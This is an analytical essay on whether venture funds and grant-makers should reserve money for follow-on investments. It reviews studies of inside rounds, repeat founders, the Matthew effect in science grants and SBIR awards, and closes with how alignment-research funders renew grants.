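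The insiders seem to have paid too much rather than exploited founders. Broughman and Fried divided the valuation in each company's last round by its sale price. After they allowed for market movements and other differences, this ratio was about 2.6 times as high for inside rounds as for outside rounds. The sample had only 45 companies, so the true figure could be anywhere from just above 1 to more than 6. They suggest that investors may have feared lawsuits from founders, wanted to avoid reporting a loss while raising their next fund, or been too optimistic.

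At almost any given date, inside rounds earned less than outside ones. Yet across all 90 rounds, the correlation between a round's IRR and whether it was an inside round was almost zero, because inside rounds were more common when prices were low. They made up none of the follow-ons in 1999 but nearly half of those in 2002 and 2003, when prices were much lower.

Broughman and Fried also drew a random sample of 102 American start-ups with a wider range of outcomes, because companies sold in two unusual years may not be typical. Inside rounds made up about 20% of the follow-on rounds at companies that went public, and more than 40% at companies that failed or remained unsold years later.

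These studies show that an inside round is a bad sign, but they don't show that the investors should have refused, because the company might have closed without the money. Suppose a fund puts $1 million into a rescue, and a later sale pays $0.9 million for the new shares and $0.6 million for the fund's old ones. If the old shares would otherwise have been worthless, the $1 million brought in $1.5 million, even though the new shares alone lost $0.1 million.

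Not every inside round is a rescue. One company in Broughman and Fried's study took inside money without looking for an outside investor, and later made considerable profits for both its founders and its investor. Fred Wilson cites Etsy and YouTube as favourite examples of insiders backing a company they liked. During the Covid pandemic, the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz had the impression that insiders were leading the most competitive rounds in their portfolios.

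### Why firms find it hard to stop

Venture firms often keep funding weak companies when they should stop. In *Throwing good money after bad?*, Guler (2007) examined American venture investments from 1989 to 2004 and interviewed people in the industry. The more of a company's funding rounds a firm had joined, the less likely it was to stop funding the company, even though expected returns fell from round to round.

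This is usually called escalation of commitment, where people put more into a failing project because they have already put so much into it. Guler found that personal bias was only part of the cause. Partners have to get along, so they may hesitate to end a colleague's investment. Co-investors and LPs also pressure firms to continue.

In *A study of decision making, capabilities and performance*, a dissertation covering investments from 1979 to 2001, Guler found that venture capital firms differed significantly in their ability to stop funding failing companies, but not in how they managed successful ones. Firms that stopped at the right time did better in the long run. More experienced firms were better at stopping, as were firms with less "organizational slack", or spare resources. Reserves are arguably a kind of slack, so large reserves might make stopping harder.

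Guler (2007), in *An Empirical Examination of Management of Real Options*, suggests that signs of progress are easier to interpret than signs of failure, so most firms respond about equally well to signs of progress. That would make it harder for funds to profit from investing more in their successful companies, because outsiders would recognise those companies too and bid up their shares.

Wilson's experience at Union Square Ventures supports Guler's account. AVC's *MBA Mondays Reblog* (2015) says the firm's defensive follow-ons have mostly been "marginal or outright bad". The firm now tries to judge each investment only by the return on the new money. This rightly ignores money already spent, but the rescue example shows that the return on new money should include any value it adds to old shares.

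### The best case for reserves

Reserves let a firm learn more about a company before investing more in it. In Tremendous' *Want to make that 3 or 4x fund an 8x?*, an angel investor (someone who puts personal money into start-ups) recalls making 11 first investments in 2022. The companies that had seemed certain to do best didn't, while two others pulled ahead and had annualized sales of $7 million and $11 million after about two years. The investor keeps half of the available money in reserve and makes follow-on investments only in the best 15% to 25% of companies.

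The most direct evidence that follow-ons can beat first cheques comes from Launchpad Venture Group, an angel group in Boston. *Which Investment Round Has the Highest Returns?* (Angel Capital Association, 2021) reports the results of 484 rounds in which Launchpad invested, each at least 18 months old. Launchpad traced every payout to the round that had supplied the money, so a company's success didn't automatically count in favour of its first round.

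First rounds returned an average of 2.5 times the money invested, and second rounds returned 3.5 times. By the reserve formula, a fund that split its money equally between the two would have had a gross multiple of 3, compared with 2.5 from first rounds alone. The advantage in annual returns was probably larger, because second-round money is usually invested for less time.

Returns generally fell with each round after the second, and rounds after the fifth did not make money on average. Exceptions included a company whose 13th round returned five times the money invested. Launchpad concludes that investing once per company may not be the best strategy, but that investors shouldn't keep following on in companies that have come to depend on them.

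Alexander Brown of Launchpad thinks angels overpay in the first round. A very young company may be worth so little that selling shares at a fair price would leave the founders with too small a stake to stay motivated. Investors therefore accept a high price, and by the second round the company is often worth that much. If Brown is right, follow-ons did well at Launchpad because prices rose more slowly than the companies' prospects improved.

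One group's average can depend heavily on a single investment, though. If Launchpad had made 100 second-round investments, one that returned 100 times the money invested would account for the whole gap between 2.5 and 3.5. The figures also include estimated values for companies that haven't been sold. Launchpad invests mainly in New England companies that sell technology-based services to other businesses, and funds that compete for the most fashionable start-ups may not get such good prices in the second round. The group and the association both promote angel investing, but neither has an obvious reason to favour second rounds over first ones.

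Later rounds also carry less risk of outright failure. PitchBook's *VC Returns by Series* (2021) puts the failure rate at 23.6% for companies at Series A and 10.8% at Series E, though it acknowledges that its data probably miss some failures. PitchBook sells data to investors of all kinds, so it has no clear stake in the debate over reserves. But a company can survive for years without making money for investors who bought its shares at a high price.

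### Many promising companies stall

Walker (2026), in *VC Reserves for Follow-On Can Hurt More Than Help*, used Carta's records to follow 547 start-ups that raised a Series B in 2018. All had already impressed investors several times, but 39% never exceeded their Series B valuation, and 66% never exceeded twice that valuation. Walker concludes that reaching a Series A or B does little to predict how a company will end up, and would reserve only about 10% of a fund for follow-on investments.

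Walker doesn't compare those figures with the results of new seed investments, which also often disappoint. Even among the most expensive tenth of companies in Othman's seed-price data, fewer than half had gained 10% or more by late 2025. A seed fund that declined to invest in any Series B round because 39% of them stall might put the money into companies that stall more often.

The average return depends mostly on the companies that did well. Suppose the 39% that stalled returned half of the investors' money, and the 27% that rose but didn't more than double returned 1.5 times. The average would then be about 3 times the money invested if the other 34% returned seven times, but only about 1.6 times if they returned three times. Walker mentions that the group includes the design-software company Figma, where following on was probably right, but doesn't give the average.

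Investors may also have been unable to realize some of the gains Walker counts. A company's highest valuation can exceed what investors received when they sold, and later rounds dilute earlier shares, so a company can double in value without doubling its share price. Carta sells software both to funds that make follow-on investments and to funds that don't, so it has no obvious reason to prefer small reserves.

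Another Carta analysis supports Othman's conclusion that expensive seed companies are better companies but not much better investments. Walker's *Consensus Venture Capital Pushes Toward Extreme Outcomes* grouped start-ups by seed valuation. In the most expensive quarter, 5.6% later reached a valuation of $1 billion, compared with 1.5% of those priced just below the median. But about 6% of the start-ups in each group reached 50 times their seed valuation.

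### Do the best funds hold larger reserves?

The most striking figures in favour of reserves come from Primary Venture Partners, a New York seed firm. According to Tremendous, Primary's partner Jason Shuman analysed more than 150 mature funds with strong returns for a 2024 report. The "great" funds averaged 18 times their money and had kept about 40% in reserve, while the "good" ones averaged 3.5 times and had kept less than 20%.

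Primary has an interest in the result. TBPN Digest's *Primary Venture Partners raises $625M Fund V* (2026) reports that the firm's latest $625 million includes a "select fund" alongside its seed fund, a name venture firms commonly give to a fund that invests in later rounds of their best companies. Shuman also said on a podcast from the law firm Proskauer that about 93% of Primary's companies had raised a Series A, about twice the usual rate. That record would make follow-ons attractive to the firm.

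The larger problem is that Shuman studied only successful funds. Large reserves concentrate a fund's money in fewer companies, which can produce both spectacular successes and terrible failures. Suppose the results of 200 invented funds look like this:

| | 100 funds with large reserves | 100 funds with small reserves |
|---|---|---|
| Successful funds | 10 return 18 times | 50 return 3.5 times |
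| Other funds | 90 return 0.5 times | 50 return 1.5 times |
| Average of all 100 | 2.25 times | 2.5 times |

An LP choosing in advance would do better, on average, with a fund that keeps small reserves. Someone who looked only at the 60 successful funds would miss this, because the 90 funds that concentrated on the wrong companies aren't among them. They would see only that every great fund had large reserves and every good fund had small ones.

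Success can also lead to large follow-ons. A fund that owns a company like Figma gets several chances to buy more shares, while a fund whose companies fail early gets none. If the 40% in Primary's report is money that funds actually spent on follow-ons, part of it may have resulted from their success rather than contributed to it.

Reserves can't explain most of the difference between returns of 3.5 and 18 times the money. If a great fund's first cheques had returned only 3.5 times, the 40% of its money in follow-ons would have had to return about 40 times to bring the whole fund to 18. Follow-ons returned 8.6 times in the successful case in Sapphire's model. At that rate, the great funds' first cheques must have returned about 24 times, so these funds had evidently picked far better companies to begin with.

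The same bias affects research on individual companies. Tunguz (2013) looked at how often venture firms followed up their seed investments in start-ups that became worth a billion dollars, so it can't show how often they followed up in failures. Othman complains that PitchBook often adds a company's seed round to its database only after the company becomes well known. AngelList competes with PitchBook as a source of such data, but the complaint is reasonable. If unsuccessful seed rounds are missing, early investments in general will look better than they were.

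### Less of the best rounds, more of the rest

Adverse selection can hurt even an investor who recognises the best companies. The founders of a popular company can turn money away, while a struggling company's existing investors have to fund the whole round. A fund's reserves can therefore shift towards its weaker companies.

Suppose, for example, that a fund owns 10% of two companies. The popular one raises $15 million, and the fund has a pro rata right to $1.5 million of the round, but the new lead investor presses the fund to take only half of that, $750,000. The struggling company needs $6 million to survive, and its four investors, including the fund, agree to invest $1.5 million each. The fund's follow-on investment in the struggling company is therefore twice as large. If the popular company returns four times the follow-on money and the struggling one returns only the amount invested,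 the fund's follow-ons earn a multiple of 2, compared with 2.5 if it had invested equal sums in both.

The AngelList study of cheque sizes offers some evidence for this. The small cheques that did best returned 1.17 times as much as typical ones, and GPs told Othman that demand from other investors had usually limited how much they could invest. But small cheques were also the most likely to lose money, and one that triples makes little difference to a fund.

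GPs could often get only small allocations in the companies that did best, which probably also explains why so few seemed good at choosing cheque sizes. Only three of the 56 ranked above the 60th percentile both before and after 2020, whereas luck alone would have put about nine there. AngelList's fees give it an interest in promoting many small investments, and the study covers only first cheques.

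Small funds now compete with very large firms for later rounds. The Fund CFO's *Rethinking VC Reserves* cites PitchBook and NVCA figures showing that three firms raised 48.1% of all American venture money in the first half of 2026. Deals of $100 million or more accounted for 87.5% of the $412.7 billion invested. AngelList is one of the newsletter's sponsors. The figures measure market concentration, not how often small funds lose their pro rata rights.

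### Hunter Walk's change of mind

In a post of July 23, 2026, Walk rejects the assumptions behind large reserves. Walk argues that information is thin, pro rata rights are unreliable and prices are high. Walk also dismisses the historical evidence that funds do slightly better if they use all their pro rata rights, arguing that the market has changed too much in the past five to ten years and that the old data were incomplete.

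Walk worries less about dilution than before. If successful companies now sell for more than ever, a fund can make plenty of money from a smaller stake. Higher valuations also mean that companies give up less equity in each round.

Walk still sees room for a few follow-ons, depending on how the GP's opinion of a company compares with the market's:

- If they agree, the fund should use its pro rata right only if it expects the company to grow another 50 or 100 times.
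- If the GP is less enthusiastic than the market, the fund should pass. It can also let other people pay for the shares through a special-purpose vehicle, a fund that invests in just one company, and might later sell some of its own stake.
- If the GP is much more enthusiastic, the fund should invest heavily, preferably before the next round raises the price.

The best argument for reserves is that a fund needs some cash to act on private information. A GP who knows something good about a company that the market doesn't should buy more, but can't if the fund has already spent everything. A special-purpose vehicle takes time to raise, and most of the profit goes to its investors. Launchpad's results suggest that private information can be valuable when early investors have a year or two to collect it.

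Reputation is another reason to follow on. In AVC's *Sunk Costs*, Wilson warns that investors who follow on in one of every ten seed investments may stop seeing the best new companies. Wilson's firm had followed on in every seed investment it made, and most of those follow-ons had been good. Wilson also takes the risk of alarming other investors more seriously than Walk does. AVC's post on outside leads notes that if a firm is known for leading inside rounds, its silence can put a founder in a difficult position.

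Walk dismisses old data, but if results from the 2010s can't justify large reserves today, they can't show that new seed investments are better either, and he offers no new figures. Wilson's claim about reputation is also old, and comes from a firm with unusually good companies. With so many seed investors now competing, founders may care more about a firm's help and less about its second cheque, or they may expect more of both.

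Haran Rosen, Montag and colleagues found in *The Lifecycle of Venture Capital Funds* (2025) that investments made earlier in a fund's life were more likely to end in a sale or stock-market listing. A firm that holds money back for four years and then spends it on new start-ups may therefore be choosing from worse options than it had at the start. That makes follow-ons look better than late investments in new start-ups, but it also favours investing most of the fund early.

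The disagreement is about how much to reserve and how firmly to commit it. The Fund CFO gives 40% to 50% as the usual reserve in early-stage funds, but the data don't clearly justify that much for a small fund without special access. The evidence fits better with a modest reserve, perhaps nearer Walker's 10%, that the firm can spend on either existing or new companies. The firm can add to this reserve by recycling, since LP agreements typically let a GP reinvest early proceeds worth up to 20% to 25% of the fund, but only during the investment period.

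### Which evidence deserves most weight?

The studies of inside rounds and of firms' failure to stop investing deserve the most weight. They track company outcomes, their authors aren't selling anything, and their findings are similar. However, they mainly cover weak companies, and firms usually hold reserves to buy more of the strong ones.

For strong companies, Launchpad's figures are the most relevant because they compare first and later investments by the same group. Othman's cheque-size study has a far larger sample but concerns a different decision, and Walker's Series B figures lack a comparison. The experiences of Walk and Wilson help explain how follow-ons go right or wrong, but not how often. Primary's report shows the largest effect but deserves the least weight, because its sample could show the same pattern even if reserves did harm.

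A better test would compare each follow-on with the best new company the same firm could have backed at the same time. Othman (2019), in *Should Seed Investors Follow On?*, ran 10,000 simulations along these lines using AngelList's records. One simulated investor made only seed investments, another always followed on at Series A, and a third followed on only if the seed investment had at least doubled in value. This design includes failed investments and compares follow-ons with a realistic alternative use of the reserves. But a fixed rule can't account for what a partner learns on a company's board, and simulated investors are never denied a place in a round.

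A fuller test would need firms' own records of every follow-on they considered, how much they asked for, how much they got, and which new companies they turned down to fund it. It would also need to account for the fact that firms don't choose their follow-ons at random. Broughman and Fried looked for a chance factor that would make inside money, meaning money from existing investors, available to some companies and not others. They tried the age of the fund, since older funds often face limits on further investments, but it predicted inside rounds too poorly to be useful.

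A group of venture firms could test this with a randomized experiment. Whenever a partner had trouble choosing between a follow-on and a new start-up, the firm would toss a coin to decide, then track both companies for ten years. Comparing the returns on follow-ons and new investments would show which to choose in close calls. Comparing the companies that won the toss with those that lost it would show whether the extra money helped them succeed. Because a few companies make most of the profit, the firms would need to pool hundreds of decisions, and probably more, to get reliable averages.

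## Do founders and scientists who succeed early succeed again, and does extra money help them?

A venture firm's record depends partly on the prices it pays for shares and may also reflect its access to popular start-ups, so it is only indirect evidence for a grant funder, who supports the people doing the work. The funder needs to know whether someone who has done well once will probably do well again, and whether more money would help. Researchers have studied both questions among start-up founders and scientists.

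Even these studies don't exactly match the funder's decision, because a founder's second company is usually a new project, and so is the work a scientist does with a later grant. The studies are evidence of whether capable people stay capable, not of whether a promising project will keep going well. Programmes that give a small grant and then a larger one for the same project are a closer match.

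### Founders with a success behind them

Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2010), in *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship*, studied 8,753 founders of 3,796 companies that had first raised venture capital by mid-2000. They counted a company as a success if it had gone public or filed to do so by the end of 2007. They adjusted for differences in industry, year, location and the experience of the investors.

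A founder whose previous company had succeeded had a 30.3% chance of succeeding with the next one, compared with 21.8% for founders whose previous company had failed and 20.9% for first-time founders. The slightly lower figures of 20% and 18% for these last two groups in Lerner (2010), *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital*, come from an earlier draft.

One success raises a founder's chance of another by nearly half, but about 70% of successful founders don't succeed again. Experience alone seems to help little, since founders who had failed once did hardly better than newcomers.

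The investor's experience also mattered, but only for some founders. The next table gives success rates for companies instead of founders, and compares companies backed by the most experienced quarter of investors with those backed by the least experienced quarter.

| Founders' record | All companies | Experienced investor | Inexperienced investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier success | 30.7% | 32.2% | 31.6% |
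| Earlier failure | 21.3% | 25.9% | 17.7% |
| First company | 17.1% | 20.9% | 14.3% |

Companies with a previously successful founder did equally well with experienced and inexperienced investors. Any investor can see that a founder's last company went public, so experienced investors may be no better at spotting these founders. The founders may also need less help. Investors' judgement, advice and contacts seem to matter most when founders have no past success.

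Venture firms did not pay significantly more for shares in companies whose founders had succeeded before. Other things being equal, these companies were therefore a good investment, unlike the most expensive seed companies in AngelList's data.

### Good timing or good management?

Some founders succeed because they enter the right industry at the right time. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52% eventually went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. To separate timing from management, Gompers and colleagues calculated the success rate of other founders who started companies in the same industry and year. They attributed the part of a founder's first result that this rate predicted to timing and the rest to management, which also includes the quality of the idea.

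Timing and management both helped predict the second company's result. Founders whose first company had better timing than three-quarters of the others had a 30.5% chance of succeeding the second time, compared with 23.7% for those whose timing was worse than that of three-quarters of the others. The corresponding figures for management were 30.5% and 23.4%.

Founders who entered a good industry in a good year tended to do so again. Gompers and colleagues argue that this shows timing is a skill, but some founders may simply have stayed in an industry during a long boom. About 60% of second companies were in the same industry as the first, and much of the repeated good timing came from internet and biotechnology companies. Once the researchers adjusted for both industry and year, the link between a founder's first and second timing was no longer statistically significant.

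Founders who had timed their first company well also did better with their second, which outperformed other companies in the same industry and year. But founders who had managed their first company well did not choose better times for their second. Gompers and colleagues think reputation explains the better performance, because engineers want to work for someone whose last company succeeded and customers trust the new company to survive. A first success could help in this way even if it was due to luck.

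Only 708 of the founders started a second company that raised venture capital. Investors probably refused to fund many of the weaker founders who had failed, so the failed founders who raised money again may have been unusually promising. If so, the study understates the difference between founders who succeed and founders who fail.

### One grant leads to another

Scientists who win early grants often win more later. They may have been better scientists from the start, or the first grant may have helped them. Sociologists call the second possibility the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which people who already have a lot are given more.

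Researchers can separate the two explanations with a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants who scored just above the cut-off for a grant with those who scored just below it. Reviewers rated the two groups almost equally, so a large difference in their later careers probably comes from the grant.

In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied the Veni, a Dutch grant of €250,000 for scientists who have recently finished a PhD.

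| Later outcome | Just won a Veni | Just missed a Veni |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the next grant, the mid-career Vidi | 59% | 40% |
| Won a Vidi | 26% | 10% |
| Was a full professor 10 to 16 years later | 28% | 19% |

Within eight years, the narrow winners had received more than twice as much from major Dutch and European grants as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000, excluding the Veni itself. Other neighbouring groups, such as clear winners and slightly clearer winners, did not differ significantly in later funding, which suggests that small differences in ability didn't cause the gap.

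The Veni did not detectably increase publications or citations. Both rose gradually with applicants' scores and did not jump at the funding cut-off. The winners therefore don't seem to have attracted later money by publishing more or better-cited work. Later reviewers may have been impressed by the earlier award, or the winners may have had more time to write a good proposal.

Some of the gap arose because narrow losers were less likely to apply for a Vidi. Among those who did apply, 44% of the narrow Veni winners succeeded (26/59), compared with 25% of the narrow losers (10/40). If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of them would have won a Vidi instead of 10%, which would have closed about a third of the gap. If the extra applicants had succeeded as often as the Veni winners, about half the gap would have closed.

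The effect seems to be smaller elsewhere. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* repeated the comparison using data from six funders in Canada and Europe. Among applicants close to the cut-off, 20% of winners and 18% of losers later received a grant from the same funder, a gap small enough that chance could explain it. A broader analysis of 109,624 applications found that earlier winners were more likely to apply again, but found no consistent evidence that reviewers scored them higher.

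A list of past grants is therefore a biased measure of ability, because it partly reflects whom earlier funders happened to choose and who kept applying. A funder who treats each grant as separate evidence of talent may be counting one lucky decision several times.

### Do scientists benefit from narrowly missing a grant?

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compares 561 junior scientists who narrowly won an R01, the standard research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with 623 who narrowly missed one between 1990 and 2005. The grants averaged $1.3 million over five years. Before the decision, the two groups were alike on all 11 characteristics the researchers checked, including publications, citations and the reputation of their institutions.

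In the ten years after narrowly missing an NIH grant, scientists who stayed in the NIH system published about as many papers as the narrow winners, and their papers had more influence. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. They received an average of $290,000 less NIH funding than the winners over those five years, and Wang and colleagues found no sign that they had made up the difference from other funders.

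But the comparison covers only the scientists who stayed. Wang and colleagues estimate that narrowly missing one grant led to a 12.6% chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system. If the weaker scientists were the ones who left, the rejected scientists who remained would look better even if they had learned nothing from rejection.

Suppose that each group contains 100 scientists who all write the same number of papers. Half of them are strong, and 20% of their papers are hits. The other half are weaker, and 8% of their papers are hits. Rejection changes nobody's ability, but it does change who stays:

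| | Strong scientists who stay | Weaker scientists who stay | Hit papers among those who stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow winners | 40 | 40 | 14.0% |
| Narrow losers | 50 | 20 | 16.6% |

The losers seem to have benefited from rejection, although it only drove the weaker ones away.

To test whether drop-out explained the difference, Wang and colleagues removed winners who had published many papers but few hits, until the same share of each group remained. The losers still did better. The team concluded that drop-out could not explain the whole difference, and that failure had probably made the losers who stayed better scientists.

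Their test doesn't rule out drop-out as the full explanation, though. In the example, removing ten of the weaker winners raises the winners' hit rate only to 14.9%, compared with 16.6% for the losers. The two groups are then equal in size, but the losers who stayed are still more select than the winners who stayed.

It is better to compare everyone who applied, including those who later dropped out. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* did this for applicants near the cut-off and found no significant difference between winners' and losers' later citation rates. The losers did better only when the comparison was limited to people who applied again, and then only over five years, not ten. The losers who reapplied already tended to have higher citation rates before they were rejected, which suggests they were stronger scientists from the start.

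One of the paper's peer reviewers noted that even the five-year result seemed to come from just one of the six funders, the Austrian Science Fund. Wang and colleagues found no earlier differences between the winners and losers who stayed at the NIH, so failure may have helped some scientists there. But drop-out could account for most, and perhaps all, of the losers' advantage.

Scientists who win a major grant often fail to win another. Haggerty and Fenton (2018), in *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators*, followed 1,496 people who received their first R01 or equivalent grant from one NIH institute between 2003 and 2010. By 2016, 57% had won new funding of the same kind.

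### A small first grant and a large second one

The US Small Business Innovation Research programme gives companies money in two stages, much as a venture fund does. In 2013, a company could receive up to $150,000 from the Department of Energy for about nine months of work to show that an idea was feasible. It could then apply for up to $1 million to develop the idea over two years. The department takes no shares in return.

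Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, compared companies just above and just below the cut-off for the first award. Competitions averaged 11 applicants and fewer than two winners. Officials ranked the applicants without knowing how many awards there would be, so they couldn't deliberately place a favourite just above the cut-off.

The first award had large effects. Howell (2014), *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, an early draft, reports that the award raised a company's chance of getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. Howell (2019), *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, a report for the department that covers competitions from 1995 to 2013, gives results for patents and company growth.

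| | First award | Second award |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum size in 2013 | $150,000 | $1 million |
| Patents, weighted by later citations | 2.5 times as many | 1.4 to 2 times as many |
| Employees | 19% more | No clear effect |
| Revenue | 15% more | No clear effect |
| Chance of venture capital | About doubled | No clear effect |

The first patent result, 2.5 times as many patents, is an increase of 150%, although the report's summary describes it as an increase of "about 250 percent". The estimate also depends heavily on the statistical model, and a simpler model gives an increase of only about 30% for each award.

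The second award cost nearly seven times as much as the first, yet its effect on patents was no larger. In 2012 the department spent $112 million on 111 second awards. Howell calculates that the same money could have funded first awards for about 750 more companies, which would have made the programme's total effect on patents about 2.5 times as large.

That calculation does not show that the department should abolish the second award. Some companies might not apply for $150,000 without the prospect of $1 million later, and the department would have to support applicants it had ranked lower. The second award also pays for later development, which may lead to products but not to more patents.

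The estimates for the second award are also less reliable. Too few companies applied in each competition to compare those on either side of a cut-off, so Howell compared all winners with all losers. If the department chose the better companies, this comparison would make the second award look more useful than it was. However, the sample was small, and the margin of error for employment is so wide that the second award might have created as many jobs as the first.

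The companies that applied for the second award were also not typical of first-stage winners. About 37% of winners didn't apply, and many of these were doing well. Of the companies that didn't apply, 19% had raised venture capital within two years of the first award, compared with 8% of those that did. Some were no longer eligible because investors owned more than half of the company, and others thought the paperwork wasn't worth the trouble.

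This is adverse selection again. Private investors had already funded some of the best companies, which left the government to choose from a weaker group. The results therefore don't show what $1 million would have done for the companies that had made the most progress. But those companies needed public money least, because private investors were willing to fund them.

Stronger evidence against repeat funding comes from companies that won several first-stage awards, usually for different projects. Howell could still use the cut-off to estimate the effect of these awards. An award led to about eight times as many citation-weighted patents among first-time applicants, but only 1.5 times as many among companies that had already won more than two awards. Howell estimates that each earlier award reduced the effect of the next by 20%. Department officials were already wary of "SBIR mills", companies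 that rely on one grant after another.

Young companies gained the most. Among companies no more than two years old, winners produced about 12 times as many patents over the next three years as they would have without the award. For older companies, the effect was much smaller and not statistically significant. The first award seems to have helped by paying for a prototype that the company could not otherwise afford. Howell thinks the award is unlikely to have worked mainly by signalling to investors that the company was good.

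### Managers who can change a grant midway

Programme directors at the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), another part of the Department of Energy, review projects as they go and can change their goals, deadlines and budgets without waiting for a second competition. *Know When to Fold 'Em* (2020), by Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, describes how the directors gave some projects more time or money and cut others short.

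This lets the funder act on what it learns, like a venture investor with a seat on the board. It also makes the benefit of extra money hard to measure. Suppose a director increases the budgets of the ten projects that are going best, and eight succeed, while only four of ten similar-sized projects with unchanged budgets do. The extra money may have helped, or the director may have picked eight projects that would have succeeded anyway.

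### Do larger grants produce less per dollar?

Studies of scientists usually find that output rises more slowly than funding. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, reviewed 92 papers on whether to give large grants to a few scientists or smaller ones to many. Most of the arguments in these papers favoured spreading the money more widely, and a substantial body of empirical research found that performance levelled off or grew more slowly as grants became larger.

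Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016) studied 12,720 Quebec researchers in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*. Both the number of papers and their influence generally showed diminishing returns to funding, and the best-funded researchers did not stand out on either measure. *Below the Surface* (2026) cites a similar finding by Fortin and Currie (2013) that scientists with more money had only slightly more impact, so those with large grants had less impact per dollar.

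These comparisons can overstate how much extra money helps, because funders tend to give more to better scientists. They can also understate it, because large grants go to fields that need expensive equipment. Papers and citations may also miss much of what a large grant pays for, such as training students or building a dataset that other scientists use.

Diminishing returns are plausible because money can't buy more of a scientist's own time. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) builds this assumption into a formula:

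output = ability × funding^γ × research time^(1 − γ)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.5 and research time stays the same, doubling a scientist's funding raises output by about 41%, and quadrupling it only doubles output.

This doesn't mean that everyone should get the same amount. Suppose a funder has $1 million to divide between Clara and David. Clara is twice as productive as David with the same money and time, and γ is 0.5.

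| Clara's grant | David's grant | Clara's output | David's output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Nothing | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| $800,000 | $200,000 | 1.79 | 0.45 | 2.24 |
| $500,000 | $500,000 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 2.12 |

The best division gives Clara four times as much as David. Giving her everything is worse than dividing the money equally, because her last $200,000 achieves less than David's first $200,000.

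The best division also depends on how sure the funder is that Clara is better. If her early success raises her expected productivity to only 1.45 times David's, about as much as a past success raised a founder's chances, she should get about twice as much money as he does (1.45² ≈ 2.1). A funder that assumes early success fully reflects productivity will give too much to those who succeed early.

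Funding cuts can still do harm even when extra money brings diminishing returns. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell summarises a study of employees on research grants at 22 American universities. When federal funding fell, researchers published less, and the loss was greatest for basic research, highly cited papers and papers in leading journals. This seems to conflict with the Dutch result, where a grant made no visible difference to publications, perhaps because a scientist who narrowly misses one grant can often keep working with other money, while a fall in funding across a whole field leaves fewer alternatives.

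### Long support for a chosen few

The best-known evidence for concentrating money comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity that supports selected biomedical scientists for years at a time. *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, compared HHMI's scientists with similarly accomplished winners of early-career prizes who relied on NIH grants.

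HHMI chooses people instead of projects. Its scientists can change direction without asking permission, and the first review, after about five years, is fairly forgiving. NIH grants are usually shorter and tied to a particular project, and they are harder to renew if the early results are poor.

The HHMI scientists went on to publish nearly twice as many papers in the most-cited 1% as expected from the comparison group. They also moved into new topics more often and published more papers that did badly by the scientists' own earlier standards. These results are consistent with taking more risks.

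These scientists already had excellent records, so the result shows that some early successes deserve more support. But it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the money, because HHMI also offered more time, freedom and prestige. HHMI also chose its scientists carefully, and its committees may have seen promise that didn't show up in the publication records Azoulay and colleagues used to match the groups.

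Other evidence also suggests that freedom matters. NBER reports that an Air Force version of the small-business programme ran two kinds of competition side by side. When the Air Force specified the technology it wanted, winning had no measurable effect on patents, venture capital or military use of the technology. When companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need, winning increased all three.

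The open competition attracted younger companies with less experience of defence work, which explains part of the difference. But even among companies that entered both kinds of competition, the open awards helped more.

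## How do funders of alignment research renew and expand grants?

Funders of AI alignment research usually give a new project a fairly small grant and decide later whether to give more. This resembles the Department of Energy's two-stage awards, except that alignment funders mostly decide on second grants case by case instead of using a fixed test. Their practices are changing quickly because much more money is arriving. In 2026 Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, gave $160 million, its biggest AI safety grant so far, to a newly founded organisation.

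Coefficient Giving changed its name from Open Philanthropy in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

### Hits-based giving

Much of Coefficient Giving's thinking about risk goes back to *Hits-based giving*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders (Karnofsky, 2016). Karnofsky compared two imaginary grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other would have a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both would prevent 500 deaths on average, so Karnofsky considered them equally promising. A funder who reasons this way will back projects that are more than 90% likely to fail, as long as success would do enough good.

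The essay borrows venture capital's idea that a few enormous successes can make up for all the failures. Karnofsky's examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's research on farming in poor countries, which led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early research on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky concluded that a funder looking for successes like these shouldn't insist on strong evidence or expert agreement, since ideas that have both probably have funders already. He also concluded that the funder should let whoever knows the subject best make the decisions, and should support strong leaders with few conditions.

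Venture investors also stop funding many projects after the first cheque. The essay gives no rule for renewing grants, beyond a hope that better ideas will gain support as they prove their value. But renewals affect its argument a great deal, because they change how much spending each success has to justify. Suppose a funder gives ten projects $1 million each and one succeeds. If only that project gets a second $1 million, its success has to justify $11 million of spending, compared with $20 million if all ten get a second $1 million.

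Coefficient Giving still makes risky bets, but it has changed how it looks for them. In the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reconsiders the funder's habit of asking whether the last dollar spent in each area does equal good. Berger writes that many of its best grants far exceeded that standard but became possible only after staff had recruited a founder or helped to create an organisation, and wants staff to put more effort into such work.

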